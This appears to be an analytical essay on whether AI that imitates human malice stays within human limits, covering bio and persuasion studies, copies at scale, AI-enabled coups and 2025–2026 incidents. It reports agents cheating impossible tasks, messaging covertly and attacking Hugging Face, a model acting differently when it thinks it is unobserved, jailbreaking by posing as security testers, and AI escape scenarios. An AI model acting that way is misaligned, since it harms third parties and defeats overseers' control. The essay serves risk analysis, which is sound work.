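The models' own mistakes seem to explain part of the result. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reread the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One task required choosing the right pieces of DNA on a computer before doing the lab work. According to the original count, 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly and only 12 of them went on to succeed, so poor lab skills seemed to be the main obstacle. But the reread showed that only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate for the lab work could therefore be as high as 41 percent instead of 21 percent. They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes.

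Nobody has shown that novices with 2026 models do better in a laboratory, and the people who used the wrong DNA might have failed anyway. Still, relying on the 2025 result would be unwise. Hong and colleagues themselves warn that it may not work as a worst-case estimate. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The two analyses are not independent, because the biosecurity organization SecureBio published both, the first jointly with researchers from RAND, and Nelly Mak co-wrote both.

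Models already do much better on written tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, some with up to 13 hours to work. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The models often scored even higher working alone. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments within their own specialties.

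The gap between performance on paper and in the laboratory makes sense for a system that learned from text, because much laboratory skill is manual or visual and people never wrote it down. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The danger would rise less than the skill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Presumably they expect motive, materials and the other steps of an attack to remain obstacles.

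### Persuading people

Persuasion matters for fraud, recruitment and politics, and an AI can do it without a body. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. The AI models included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and had instructions to persuade by giving information.

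The human persuaders were much better than average. Some had come through a four-round tournament among 1,154 people. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours on average and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how much opinions shifted compared with those of people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

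| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but they didn't improve by a statistically significant amount. The best of the 275 individuals in the first two experiments had an estimated effect 4 points below the AI's average.

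In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by about 7 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted the shift in opinion. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, and people could barely tell when a partner's claims were false, which would be useful to a fraudster.

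This result gives mixed support to the human-ceiling argument. Message for message, the AI was about as good as some of the world's best debaters, as we would expect of a good imitator if the argument were right. But it writes faster than people do, so a single conversation with it was more persuasive than one with any person tested. These were also finished chat models, so some of their skill may come from reinforcement learning instead of imitation.

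*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) tested something closer to crime by having a language model and human operators follow the same scam instructions in text conversations. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper on fraud with generative AI, describes the conversations as lasting a week. When the partner made a request at the end, 46 percent of the people talking to the AI complied, compared with 18 percent of those talking to a human, and participants also trusted the AI more. The human operators were not necessarily skilled criminals, so the comparison is better evidence about ordinary scammers than about the best ones. The result still makes the clumsy villains of the role-play test less reassuring, because a model can apparently win a stranger's trust even if it can't write a convincing scheming queen.

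### Compared with a single offender

Models most clearly exceed any one criminal in breadth of knowledge. Madoff relied on programmers and office staff, but someone using a model that could do all of their jobs would not need to recruit accomplices.

In text conversations with strangers, models are also more persuasive than any individual in these experiments, as long as the models can write at their own speed. But many of the worst offenders didn't rely on text conversations with strangers. Madoff's customers trusted him because of his reputation and because people they knew had invested. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's lead may not extend to persuaders the audience already knows.

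In the laboratory, a trained biologist with bad intentions is still more dangerous than a novice using 2025 models. There is no equivalent comparison for 2026 models.

There is even less evidence about the skills of a dictator, who has to hold a movement together for years. Five to ten months after the persuasion experiments, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But the participants had discussed each topic only briefly, and nobody has measured the effect of a year of daily conversations.

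## What changes when one malicious imitation can be copied and run at scale?

Unlike a human criminal, a model can run in as many copies as the available computers can support. The two bounds on an imitator's behavior each apply to only a single run. If enough copies worked together, a model no cleverer or crueler than some real person could do far more harm than that person ever did.

### As many copies as a large country has people

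Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known version of this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. He sets aside why AI systems would want to overthrow humanity and asks whether they could if they coordinated. He thinks they could win even with only ordinary human abilities, because there could be so many of them. The usual answer instead involves a superintelligence that invents new weapons or manipulates everyone.

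His reason is that developing a model takes far more computing than using it. He took his inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and chose values that fit human-level AI arriving around 2036:

- Training the model takes 10^30 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic).
- Running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second.

Dividing the computing used to train the model by the computing one copy needs per second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of work by one copy. Whoever trained the model could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year with the same amount of computing. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats this number as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and research how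 to run more copies on each computer.

Both inputs are guesses, and the number of copies depends on their ratio. If running a copy took ten times as much computing, there would be a tenth as many copies. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 10^24 FLOP per year for the hardest human tasks, about 300 times Karnofsky's figure. That would reduce his 300 million copies to one million. *GATE* also allows for an error of a factor of 100 in either direction, so the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to 100 million.

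Later estimates start from the computers that companies own or will own. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) divides the computing power that the largest AI company might have in 2030 by that of a human brain, which could be anywhere from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), by the research organization Epoch AI, compares amounts of text instead. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's models could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in a working day, so OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million people. But on a set of software tasks, GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do what a person does in a day, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million people. Epoch AI combines the two methods into a middle estimate of 7 million.

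*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method for AI researchers. Its authors include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academics.

| Estimate | Whose computers | Copies, or equivalent human workers |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Developer of the first human-level model, around 2036 | About 300 million |
| Davidson and colleagues | Largest AI company in 2030 | 1 million to 10 billion |
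| Epoch AI | OpenAI in 2025 | 400,000 to 300 million |
| Chan and colleagues | OpenAI in 2026 | 2 million to 200 million |

Unlike the other figures, the last two count human working days, and only on tasks that models can do. Epoch AI points out that 7 million digital workers couldn't replace 7 million employees, because current models fail at many parts of most jobs. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a brain gives only about 100,000 workers. Still, even the lowest of these numbers is more than 5,000 times the number of hijackers on 9/11.

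Copies can also think faster than people, and Amodei expects future models to work at 10 to 100 times human speed. Davidson and colleagues calculate that a copy thinking ten times as fast, around the clock, would do 30 working days of thinking in one day. But running copies faster leaves computing power for fewer of them. A company that could run ten million copies at human speed could run about one million at ten times that speed, so multiplying the largest number of copies by the highest speed would count the same computing power twice.

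Most offenders could not afford to run this many copies. Epoch AI estimates that an hour's worth of software debugging costs $1 to $10 with GPT-5, compared with $50 to $100 for a human. With $1 million, a fraudster could buy about 55 to 550 years of work from a model, or 6 to 11 years from people. That is a big increase, but far short of a million workers. Running a million copies for one working year each would cost about $2 billion to $18 billion, so only a large company, a government or somebody who had broken into their computers could do it.

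This protection is temporary. According to Chan and colleagues, the price of reaching a fixed level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the ability. Even at the slowest rate, the $18 billion would fall to $2 billion in a year.

### More hours, and what they can't buy

Time limits copies much less than it limits people. An average American works about 1,800 hours a year, while a copy can work all 8,760. For some crimes, more hours lead directly to more harm. A scammer can keep up only so many friendly conversations at once, but a million copies could hold a million at the same time.

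A single complicated plan is much harder to divide. If 5 percent of the work has to happen in order, a million copies can finish the plan at most 20 times as fast as one copy, however finely the rest is divided. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page summarizes an argument by the economist Phil Trammell that even millions of virtual researchers may make limited progress, because somebody has to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. A criminal organization has the same problem. Copies that think faster can shorten the thinking steps, but they still have to wait for a victim to make a bank transfer or for cells to grow.

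The physical world is the biggest remaining obstacle to the worst crimes. Chan and colleagues say that scientific experiments and supply chains for specialized materials could slow down even superhuman systems. The same obstacle could limit what AI does for ordinary business. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* estimates that automating every job that people can do remotely would double the size of the economy on cautious assumptions and multiply it by more than ten on optimistic ones. Much of the difference depends on how far remote work can substitute for physical work, which nobody knows for the economy or for crime.

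Karnofsky answers that AI systems don't need bodies, because they could pay or trick people into helping, control robots remotely and buy what they need with money they earn online. This is plausible for many purposes. But every person they recruited could become suspicious and call the police, so relying on people brings back the limit that accomplices impose. General-purpose robots would remove that limit, but robots that can do all human physical work don't exist yet.

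Copying a malicious AI increases the potential harm from fraud more directly than the potential harm from a biological attack. Fraudsters mainly lack hours of convincing conversation, which copies supply. Someone trying to make a pathogen needs laboratory skill and materials, and the thousandth copy of an AI adviser adds little to the first one's advice.

### Accomplices who can't refuse

Bernard Madoff needed a handful of accomplices to run his fraud, and Hitler needed the cooperation of millions. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could let someone seize a country without such help. Even a dictator depends on soldiers to use force, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. All of them can refuse, resign or tell someone, which gives ordinary people some power over their rulers. If AI systems did these jobs and obeyed one person, that person would no longer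 depend on people who could refuse.

One of their examples of refusal is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when US President Richard Nixon ordered the Justice Department to fire the prosecutor investigating him. The department's two most senior officials resigned instead. The third carried out the order, so the refusals didn't stop the firing, but they made the abuse obvious to the country, and Nixon resigned the next year.

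Coups often need very few people. Davidson and colleagues report that 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. They succeeded because the rest of the army didn't intervene. In mature democracies, soldiers mostly stay loyal to the elected government and expect other soldiers to do the same, which makes a small coup hopeless. AI soldiers are dangerous partly because they would replace the people who might stop a coup.

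An AI workforce could end up loyal to one person in several ways. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues describe, a government under military pressure buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling what they should do when the two conflict. In another, the head of an AI company instructs its AI developers to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models build the generation after them, and eventually the army buys drones whose software descends from the compromised models. Someone with sole access to the best AI systems could also use them to plan the takeover or to hack military equipment.

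Copying also lets a plotter test arguments in secret. Asking an officer whether he would support a coup is dangerous, because he may report the conversation. But someone with a private copy of the model that controls the army's drones could ask it thousands of times, with a different legal justification each time, and then use the most successful one on the real drones. Davidson and colleagues expect a leader with enough computing power to search for arguments this way.

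Defenders of the human-ceiling argument can reasonably reply that some soldiers refuse to fire on their own people, so a faithful imitation of soldiers should sometimes refuse too. If AI soldiers purely imitated a varied group of people, some of that protection would survive. But governments and companies buy AI to get work done, and they will probably train it to obey. Copies would also vary less than people in whether they refuse. If one officer in ten would refuse an illegal order, about 100 of 1,000 officers would refuse, and some would warn others. If 1,000 copies reasoned alike in the same situation, they might all obey.

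The same uniformity could make AI forces safer than human ones if developers got the training right, since all the copies might refuse to help with a coup. Davidson and colleagues recommend training models never to do so and having independent groups test whether they would. A developer can put a model through thousands of simulated coups before deploying it, which no army can do with its soldiers.

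Amodei has a similar worry about existing autocracies. Their rulers have to find people willing to carry out cruel orders, and there are limits to what most people will do. He adds that AI could read a whole population's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, which no secret police force ever had enough staff to do.

This all concerns systems much more capable than today's, and nobody has carried out a coup this way. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many people would try to seize power, so they don't answer the reply that such people are rare. But a coup needs only one such person in the right office, and they explain convincingly why that person has needed so much help until now. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out another weakness in the plotter's position. A leader without human supporters has to trust the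 AI, and could not easily use people to control it if it seized power for itself. This might deter a careful plotter, but it would make a reckless one more dangerous.

### Punishment, death and opposition

Punishment deters people because they have only one life and don't want to spend it in prison. Deleting one copy of a model doesn't harm the other copies. If a person is directing the copies, a court can still punish that person, but fewer people can testify because the copies have replaced human accomplices. If the copies are acting unasked, a court can punish only the people who built or ran them, so the threat of punishment works only by making those people more careful.

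Running many copies can make detection easier. Suppose each copy had an independent one in 1,000 chance of making a mistake that exposed the whole operation. The operation would almost certainly stay hidden with one copy, but its chance of staying hidden would fall to about 37 percent with 1,000 copies and to less than one in 20,000 with 10,000. A million scam conversations would also leave a million sets of records, many of them similar. Copying is therefore less useful for a crime that has to stay secret for decades, as Madoff's did, than for one that is over before anyone can respond.

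Karnofsky thinks copies could avoid this by behaving well until they had a good chance of winning, as people do before a revolution. That requires every copy to be patient. Copies imitating an impulsive criminal probably wouldn't be, so the strategy is more plausible for copies imitating a disciplined conspirator.

A suicide attacker can act only once, but a model that directs an attack can direct another the next day. A company can delete a model that only it holds, but it can't recall one whose parameters it has published or that thieves have copied. Karnofsky doesn't think shutdown is a reliable defense even against models that companies do hold. He suggests that AI systems could get human allies to rent servers for them, or make a company's computers look as if they were doing normal work.

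For tyranny, AI's ability to outlast the ruler may matter more than the number of copies. No dictator has ruled past his own death, and successors often want something different. Davidson and colleagues warn that AI systems could keep pursuing a ruler's goals far into the future. A regime that controlled the whole world in this way would count as existential harm on the scale used here, even if its founder's motives were no worse than those of past dictators. If it controlled only one country, other countries could still bring it down.

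Copying changes organized opposition less predictably than it changes the other limits, because the other side can also run copies. In computer security, Chan and colleagues expect attackers and defenders to be able to keep pace with each other because both work at AI speed, though organizations that rely on people to install fixes may be slower. Biology favors the attacker. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

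Defenders also need models about as good as the attacker's. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. Davidson, in work that his coup report cites as forthcoming, estimates a 40 percent chance that the first four months after AI takes over all AI research will bring as much progress as three years do now. If that happens, opponents only four months behind could face a much stronger system. This is a forecast about a situation that has never occurred, so it shouldn't carry too much weight.

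Karnofsky raises a different problem with relying on a balance of power. Spreading AI systems across many governments and companies doesn't help if the systems cooperate with one another against people. His argument assumes this cooperation from the start. Imitations of selfish people might not cooperate, because two copies of an aspiring dictator might each want to be the dictator. They would have less reason to fight if they shared a goal that didn't depend on which of them was in charge.

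### A thousand malicious copies, or a million

How much opposition a malicious copy faces from other copies depends on whether they turn malicious separately or together. Suppose a company runs a million copies of a model, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of being malicious.

If a million copies are independent, like separate draws from a very large population, about 1,000 will be malicious. That number will hardly vary, and the chance of more than 1,200 is below one in a billion.

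If all million copies share one persona, there is a 99.9 percent chance that none is malicious and a 0.1 percent chance that all are. The average is still 1,000 malicious copies, although the company never gets that number.

A middle case is ten independently trained models with 100,000 copies each, where all the copies of one model share its persona.

| | Independent copies | Ten separate models | One shared persona |
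|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of malicious copies | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of at least one malicious copy | Nearly 100% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that most copies are malicious | Practically zero | About 1 in 5 quadrillion | 0.1% |

If harm is proportional to the number of malicious copies, expected harm is the same in all three situations, so the average-case bound can't be used to distinguish them. Harm is roughly proportional for small frauds, where each copy cheats different victims.

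A coup needs enough participants to succeed. A thousand rebellious drones in an army of a million would probably lose, but if all million rebelled, no other drones would oppose them. A shared persona is therefore far worse than independent copies, even though the average number of rebels is the same. Independent copies are worse for a crime that needs only one offender, such as releasing a pathogen that any copy could help make. Some of them would almost certainly be willing to do it, while a shared persona would leave a 99.9 percent chance that none was.

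People's actions are closer to independent than those of identical copies, although propaganda and fear can push many people in the same direction at once. Malicious people usually live among a large majority who would report, resist or arrest them. The worst-case bound on an imitator compares each copy with one person and leaves out this majority. A million copies of one fraudster might each do only what he would do, but no human society has ever been made up entirely of copies of one person.

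Real models probably have both independent and shared malice. Malice that comes from one conversation is largely independent, since another user's copy has a different context, while malice from training is shared because every copy has the same parameters. Emergent misalignment is partly shared, and the hidden loyalties that Davidson and colleagues fear would be entirely shared.

Copies that start out independent can also influence one another if they can communicate, as about 1,200 OpenAI agents did in July 2026 when they were supposed to be working separately. In the mixture picture, a message from a malicious copy is context that raises the odds of a malicious persona in every copy that reads it.

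Malice shared by every copy should be easier to find before release, because testing one copy tests them all. But testing may miss it if the model behaves differently during tests. Amodei writes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized some of Anthropic's tests as tests, and that another model behaved worse after researchers altered it internally to believe it was not being tested.

### Using copies to check copies

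Companies could have imitators check one another, as banks require two people to approve a large payment. If each copy independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being malicious, and every important action needs approval from two other copies, all three will be malicious only one time in a billion. If the copies share a persona, the probability is still one in 1,000, the same as with no checking.

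Checking therefore works much better when the checkers come from a different source than the model they check. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Amodei doubts that different suppliers are as independent as they look, because companies use similar training methods, which may fail in similar ways, and many models could descend from a few original ones. Partly independent suppliers can still reduce the risk. If a second supplier's model were malicious in one of every ten cases where the first one was, requiring both to agree would cut the risk tenfold, which is far short of a thousandfold but well worth having.

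Controlling access raises a harder problem. Limiting who can run the most capable models, and how many copies, would keep a terrorist or a fraudster from assembling a large workforce, but it would give those who kept access an advantage over everyone else. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to restrict their most dangerous systems even among their own employees, but chief executives or heads of state, who already have a great deal of power, may be able to demand an exception.

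Karnofsky also sees a danger in limiting the total number of copies. If the world had plenty of computers but ran human-level AI on very few of them, any system that escaped could spread quickly and would meet few AI competitors. He describes this, in the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase, as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." His argument assumes that the escaped copies could pay for or break into those computers unnoticed.

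Davidson and colleagues suggest sharing powerful systems among several organizations that can watch one another, instead of releasing them to everyone or leaving them with one leader. They also want security strict enough to stop a company's senior executives from secretly running unrestricted copies. A simpler protection against fraud is to limit how many copies one customer can run, since a scam that needs a million conversations fails if the provider closes the account after a hundred.

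## What harm have AI systems already done in the role of criminals and spies?

Criminals and spies have used AI systems to do large parts of their work since at least 2025, and in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents broke into a company's computers without anyone telling them to. These cases come closest to directly testing the claim that human-level malice is already catastrophic when automated.

The main cases are better evidence about the effects of scale than of imitation, because all the language models involved were trained with reinforcement learning as well as imitation, and that probably accounts for some of their skill at long tasks.

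### Espionage with few spies

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers were using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

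People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude worked on a break-in for 1 to 4 hours, and the human operator worked on it for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude extracted and sorted data for 2 to 6 hours, and the operator worked for 5 to 20 minutes. Claude therefore worked roughly 20 to 30 times as long as the operator, so one person could in theory have run about 20 such jobs at once, which a spy agency would normally need a team to do.

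Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as login details that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its claims. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It also warns that less experienced groups could now potentially attack on this scale, but that is a prediction, and the group it caught was well funded and professionally organized.

The hackers got Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of security firms testing their clients' defenses. So Claude was playing an honest security tester, and all the malice came from the people giving the instructions. Limiting how malicious an AI's persona can be would not have helped here.

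Anthropic gives no estimate of the damage. Stolen secrets can do harm for years without anyone measuring it, but nothing in the public account comes close to large-scale harm. Anthropic also sees only what people do with its own models, and a company reporting on its own product has some interest in how impressive the attack and the response look.

### Extortion and fraud

A few months earlier, criminals had used Claude Code for extortion. They stole data from 17 organizations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. According to Particle News, citing Anthropic, they demanded ransoms of between about $75,000 and more than $500,000. Even if all 17 victims had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million. That is less than 1% of even $1 billion, and large harm is measured in billions.

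The criminals let Claude make some of the important decisions. *Generative AI as a Cybercrime Assistant* (Schneier, 2025) relays an account in which Claude chose which data to steal and worked out the ransom from each victim's finances. The criminals still directed their operation much more closely than the spies directed theirs a few months later.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) also describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who had an AI write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, and then sold it. The AI supplied a skill the criminal lacked. In 2025 the FBI received only 16 complaints that involved both ransomware and AI, and none of the victims reported a loss. Ransomware victims often leave lost business and repairs out of their reports, though, so the true cost was probably higher than zero.

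Fraud accounts for most of the reported losses from AI-related crime. The latest official figures are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints with some connection to AI, with losses of $893 million. Investment scams made up 71 percent of those losses. According to the FBI, scammers use AI to hold thousands of conversations that look different to each victim, and to fake videos of celebrities and chief executives.

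Many separate criminals committed these crimes, and nobody knows how much of the work AI did for them. If AI made each scam much more effective, victims should lose more when AI is involved. Dividing the FBI's losses by its complaints gives a mixed answer:

| Type of fraud | Complaints mentioning AI | Average loss, AI mentioned | Average loss, AI not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $145,000 | $117,000 |
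| Business email | 135 | $224,000 | $122,000 |
| Tech support | 574 | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Romance | 626 | $30,000 | $40,000 |

Romance scam victims who mentioned AI lost a quarter less on average than those who didn't. This is surprising because romance scams depend most on long, friendly conversations, where experiments on persuasion and trust suggest AI would have an advantage. The comparison is rough, since victims who notice an AI may catch on sooner, and it doesn't measure whether AI lets scammers reach more people.

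The $893 million figure could be too low or too high. The FBI thinks many victims don't realize that AI was involved, and points out that investment scams as a whole cost over $8 billion. That comparison is weak evidence of an undercount, because most of those scammers may not have used AI. The figure could be too high because it counts a victim's whole loss even if AI only produced a fake video, and some of those victims would have lost the money anyway.

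AI-related losses were about 4 percent of the $20.9 billion in total losses that the security news site SecureWorld (2026) reports for the same year. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, tries to correct for unreported crimes. It estimates that AI-enabled fraud caused $6.3 billion in losses, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), which is about seven times the FBI's figure. The group's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's, so it probably scaled up the FBI's number for AI instead of using separate evidence.

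If the higher estimate is right, AI-related fraud in the United States caused large harm in 2025. It would be the only case here to do so, and the harm is the total from thousands of separate crimes. Bernard Madoff's single fraud cost his customers more than 20 times the FBI's figure for AI-related losses.

Scammers could already work at scale without AI. Call centers that impersonate government officials or tech support staff cost Americans over $2.9 billion in 2025, and organized criminals run compounds of scammers in Southeast Asia. AI competes with this cheap human labor, which may be why it hasn't yet transformed scamming.

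### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack by launching tens of thousands of agents. Each was supposed to work alone on a task such as breaking into a piece of software and retrieving a hidden answer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

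OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve, and instead of giving up they looked for ways to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that came up in the agents' messages were among those 198.

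Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they believed that the scoring system would also check how they got it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The scoring system did not make this check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

The measured harm was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials, and that the company found no tampering with the public models. It was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. The agents also got into other outside companies' systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and gained control of part of OpenAI's own research computers. Nobody has published a cost for any of this, but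 the harm looks far from large.

The agents' motives don't fit a malevolent persona very well. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But some agents reasoned that the attack was probably unauthorized and joined in anyway. The attack was on a real company, unlike the simulated blackmail tests.

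Agents also influenced one another through messages. One hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems but went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused to take part, and some even destroyed files to stop a transfer of private data, so the copies behaved less uniformly than a single shared persona would. Many of the roughly 500 agents that didn't join the attack had probably stopped running before it began, so they can't all be counted as refusers.

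Together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. They also interfered with one another, and one group complained that another was blocking its work and ignoring requests to pause. This fits the earlier point that extra copies help less when they need coordination.

Human lapses contributed to the attack. OpenAI ran the tests with weaker safeguards than its products have, and some of its staff had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet as early as late May. OpenAI found that the setup it uses for ChatGPT can make this kind of break-in more than 100 times less likely, and that its monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not realize that its own agents were responsible until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

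METR's investigation had limits too. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, though they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication. METR also says that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

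This was probably the most serious incident of its kind, but there have been others. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

OpenAI attributes much of the behavior to reinforcement learning. A training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack rewarded complex cheating, which became more common during the run. OpenAI also believes the secret messaging grew out of training in which agents were meant to cooperate. Cohen and Hutter, who see the danger in reward-seeking systems, could fairly cite this incident as evidence. A person copying an ordinary security tester would probably have reported that the task was broken.

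### How the cases compare with the three levels

| Case | Who directed it | AI's part in the work | Reach | Measured harm | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, 2025 | A state-sponsored group | 80–90% of tactical work | About 30 targets, a handful breached | No estimate | Below large, as far as anyone knows |
| Extortion, 2025 | Criminals | Much of the work, including setting ransoms | 17 organizations | Demands of $75,000 to over $500,000 each | Below large |
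| AI-related fraud, 2025 | Many separate criminals | Unknown | 22,364 complaints to the FBI | $893 million reported | Just below large, or large if the $6.3 billion estimate is right |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Nobody | All of it | Hugging Face and several other companies | Limited internal data and credentials | Below large |

None of these cases comes close to global harm, which gives skeptics a good argument. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. If only 1 percent of them have the malevolent traits that surveys detect, millions of such people have had access to a capable assistant. If automating ordinary human malice were enough to cause a catastrophe, some of them should have done more harm than this. On this view, motive, money and access to the physical world probably still limit them, as they always have.

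Others explain the same facts by safeguards, unskilled models and the short time that capable agents have existed. The short time is their strongest argument. If AI systems able to carry out most of an attack have been widely available for a year and a half, and they cause a global disaster once every five years on average, the chance of seeing none so far would still be about 74 percent. Records of deadly attacks by human terrorists begin in 1968, and the first attack on the scale of 9/11 came 33 years later. The lack of AI disasters so far is, however, strong evidence against frequent ones. If they happened every three months on average, the chance of having seen none would be about one in 400.

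Safeguards are a less complete explanation. They helped in the espionage case, where Anthropic closed the hackers' accounts as it found them over ten days, but they can't restrain someone who runs an open model privately. If open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, as Chan and colleagues report, anyone with enough computing power has been able to run a model comparable to the one the spies used since early 2026. The lack of a known disaster since then slightly supports the skeptics, though such attackers would be the hardest to identify.

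Safeguards meant to stop attackers can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, the models' filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. The company used an open model without those filters instead and finished in hours what would usually take days.

Limited skill also explains part of the record, since Claude's invented findings slowed the spies down. That limitation is probably shrinking. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that its tests showed cyber capabilities doubling in six months. The AI systems in these cases also became more autonomous within about a year. Criminals closely directed an AI, then spies mostly supervised one, and then agents attacked a company on their own. One of the METR investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the agents' attack "a major warning shot" and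 thought it might be the last such warning.

The trend in harm is much less clear than the trend in autonomy. The attack with no human direction did less measurable damage than ordinary fraud does every day, and three notable cases are too few to establish a trend. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance and biological misuse, but it can include only the misuse that the company found.

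Overall fraud losses don't show a sudden jump either. Investment scams cost victims who complained to the FBI $4.6 billion in 2023, $6.6 billion in 2024 and $8.6 billion in 2025, an increase of about $2 billion each year. The FBI first published AI-related losses in its 2025 report, so nobody can compare those losses from one year to the next until it publishes its 2026 figures.

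## Does any useful form of the human bound survive?

AI systems that can do most of the work of a crime are too new for the recorded cases to prove that imitators are safe, so a guarantee would have to come from the imitation itself. The claim that an imitator does nothing worse than people do could mean that it is no worse than the worst person it learned from, no worse on average than people are, or no worse than a group its developers chose, and each version protects against different things.

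### No worse on average than people

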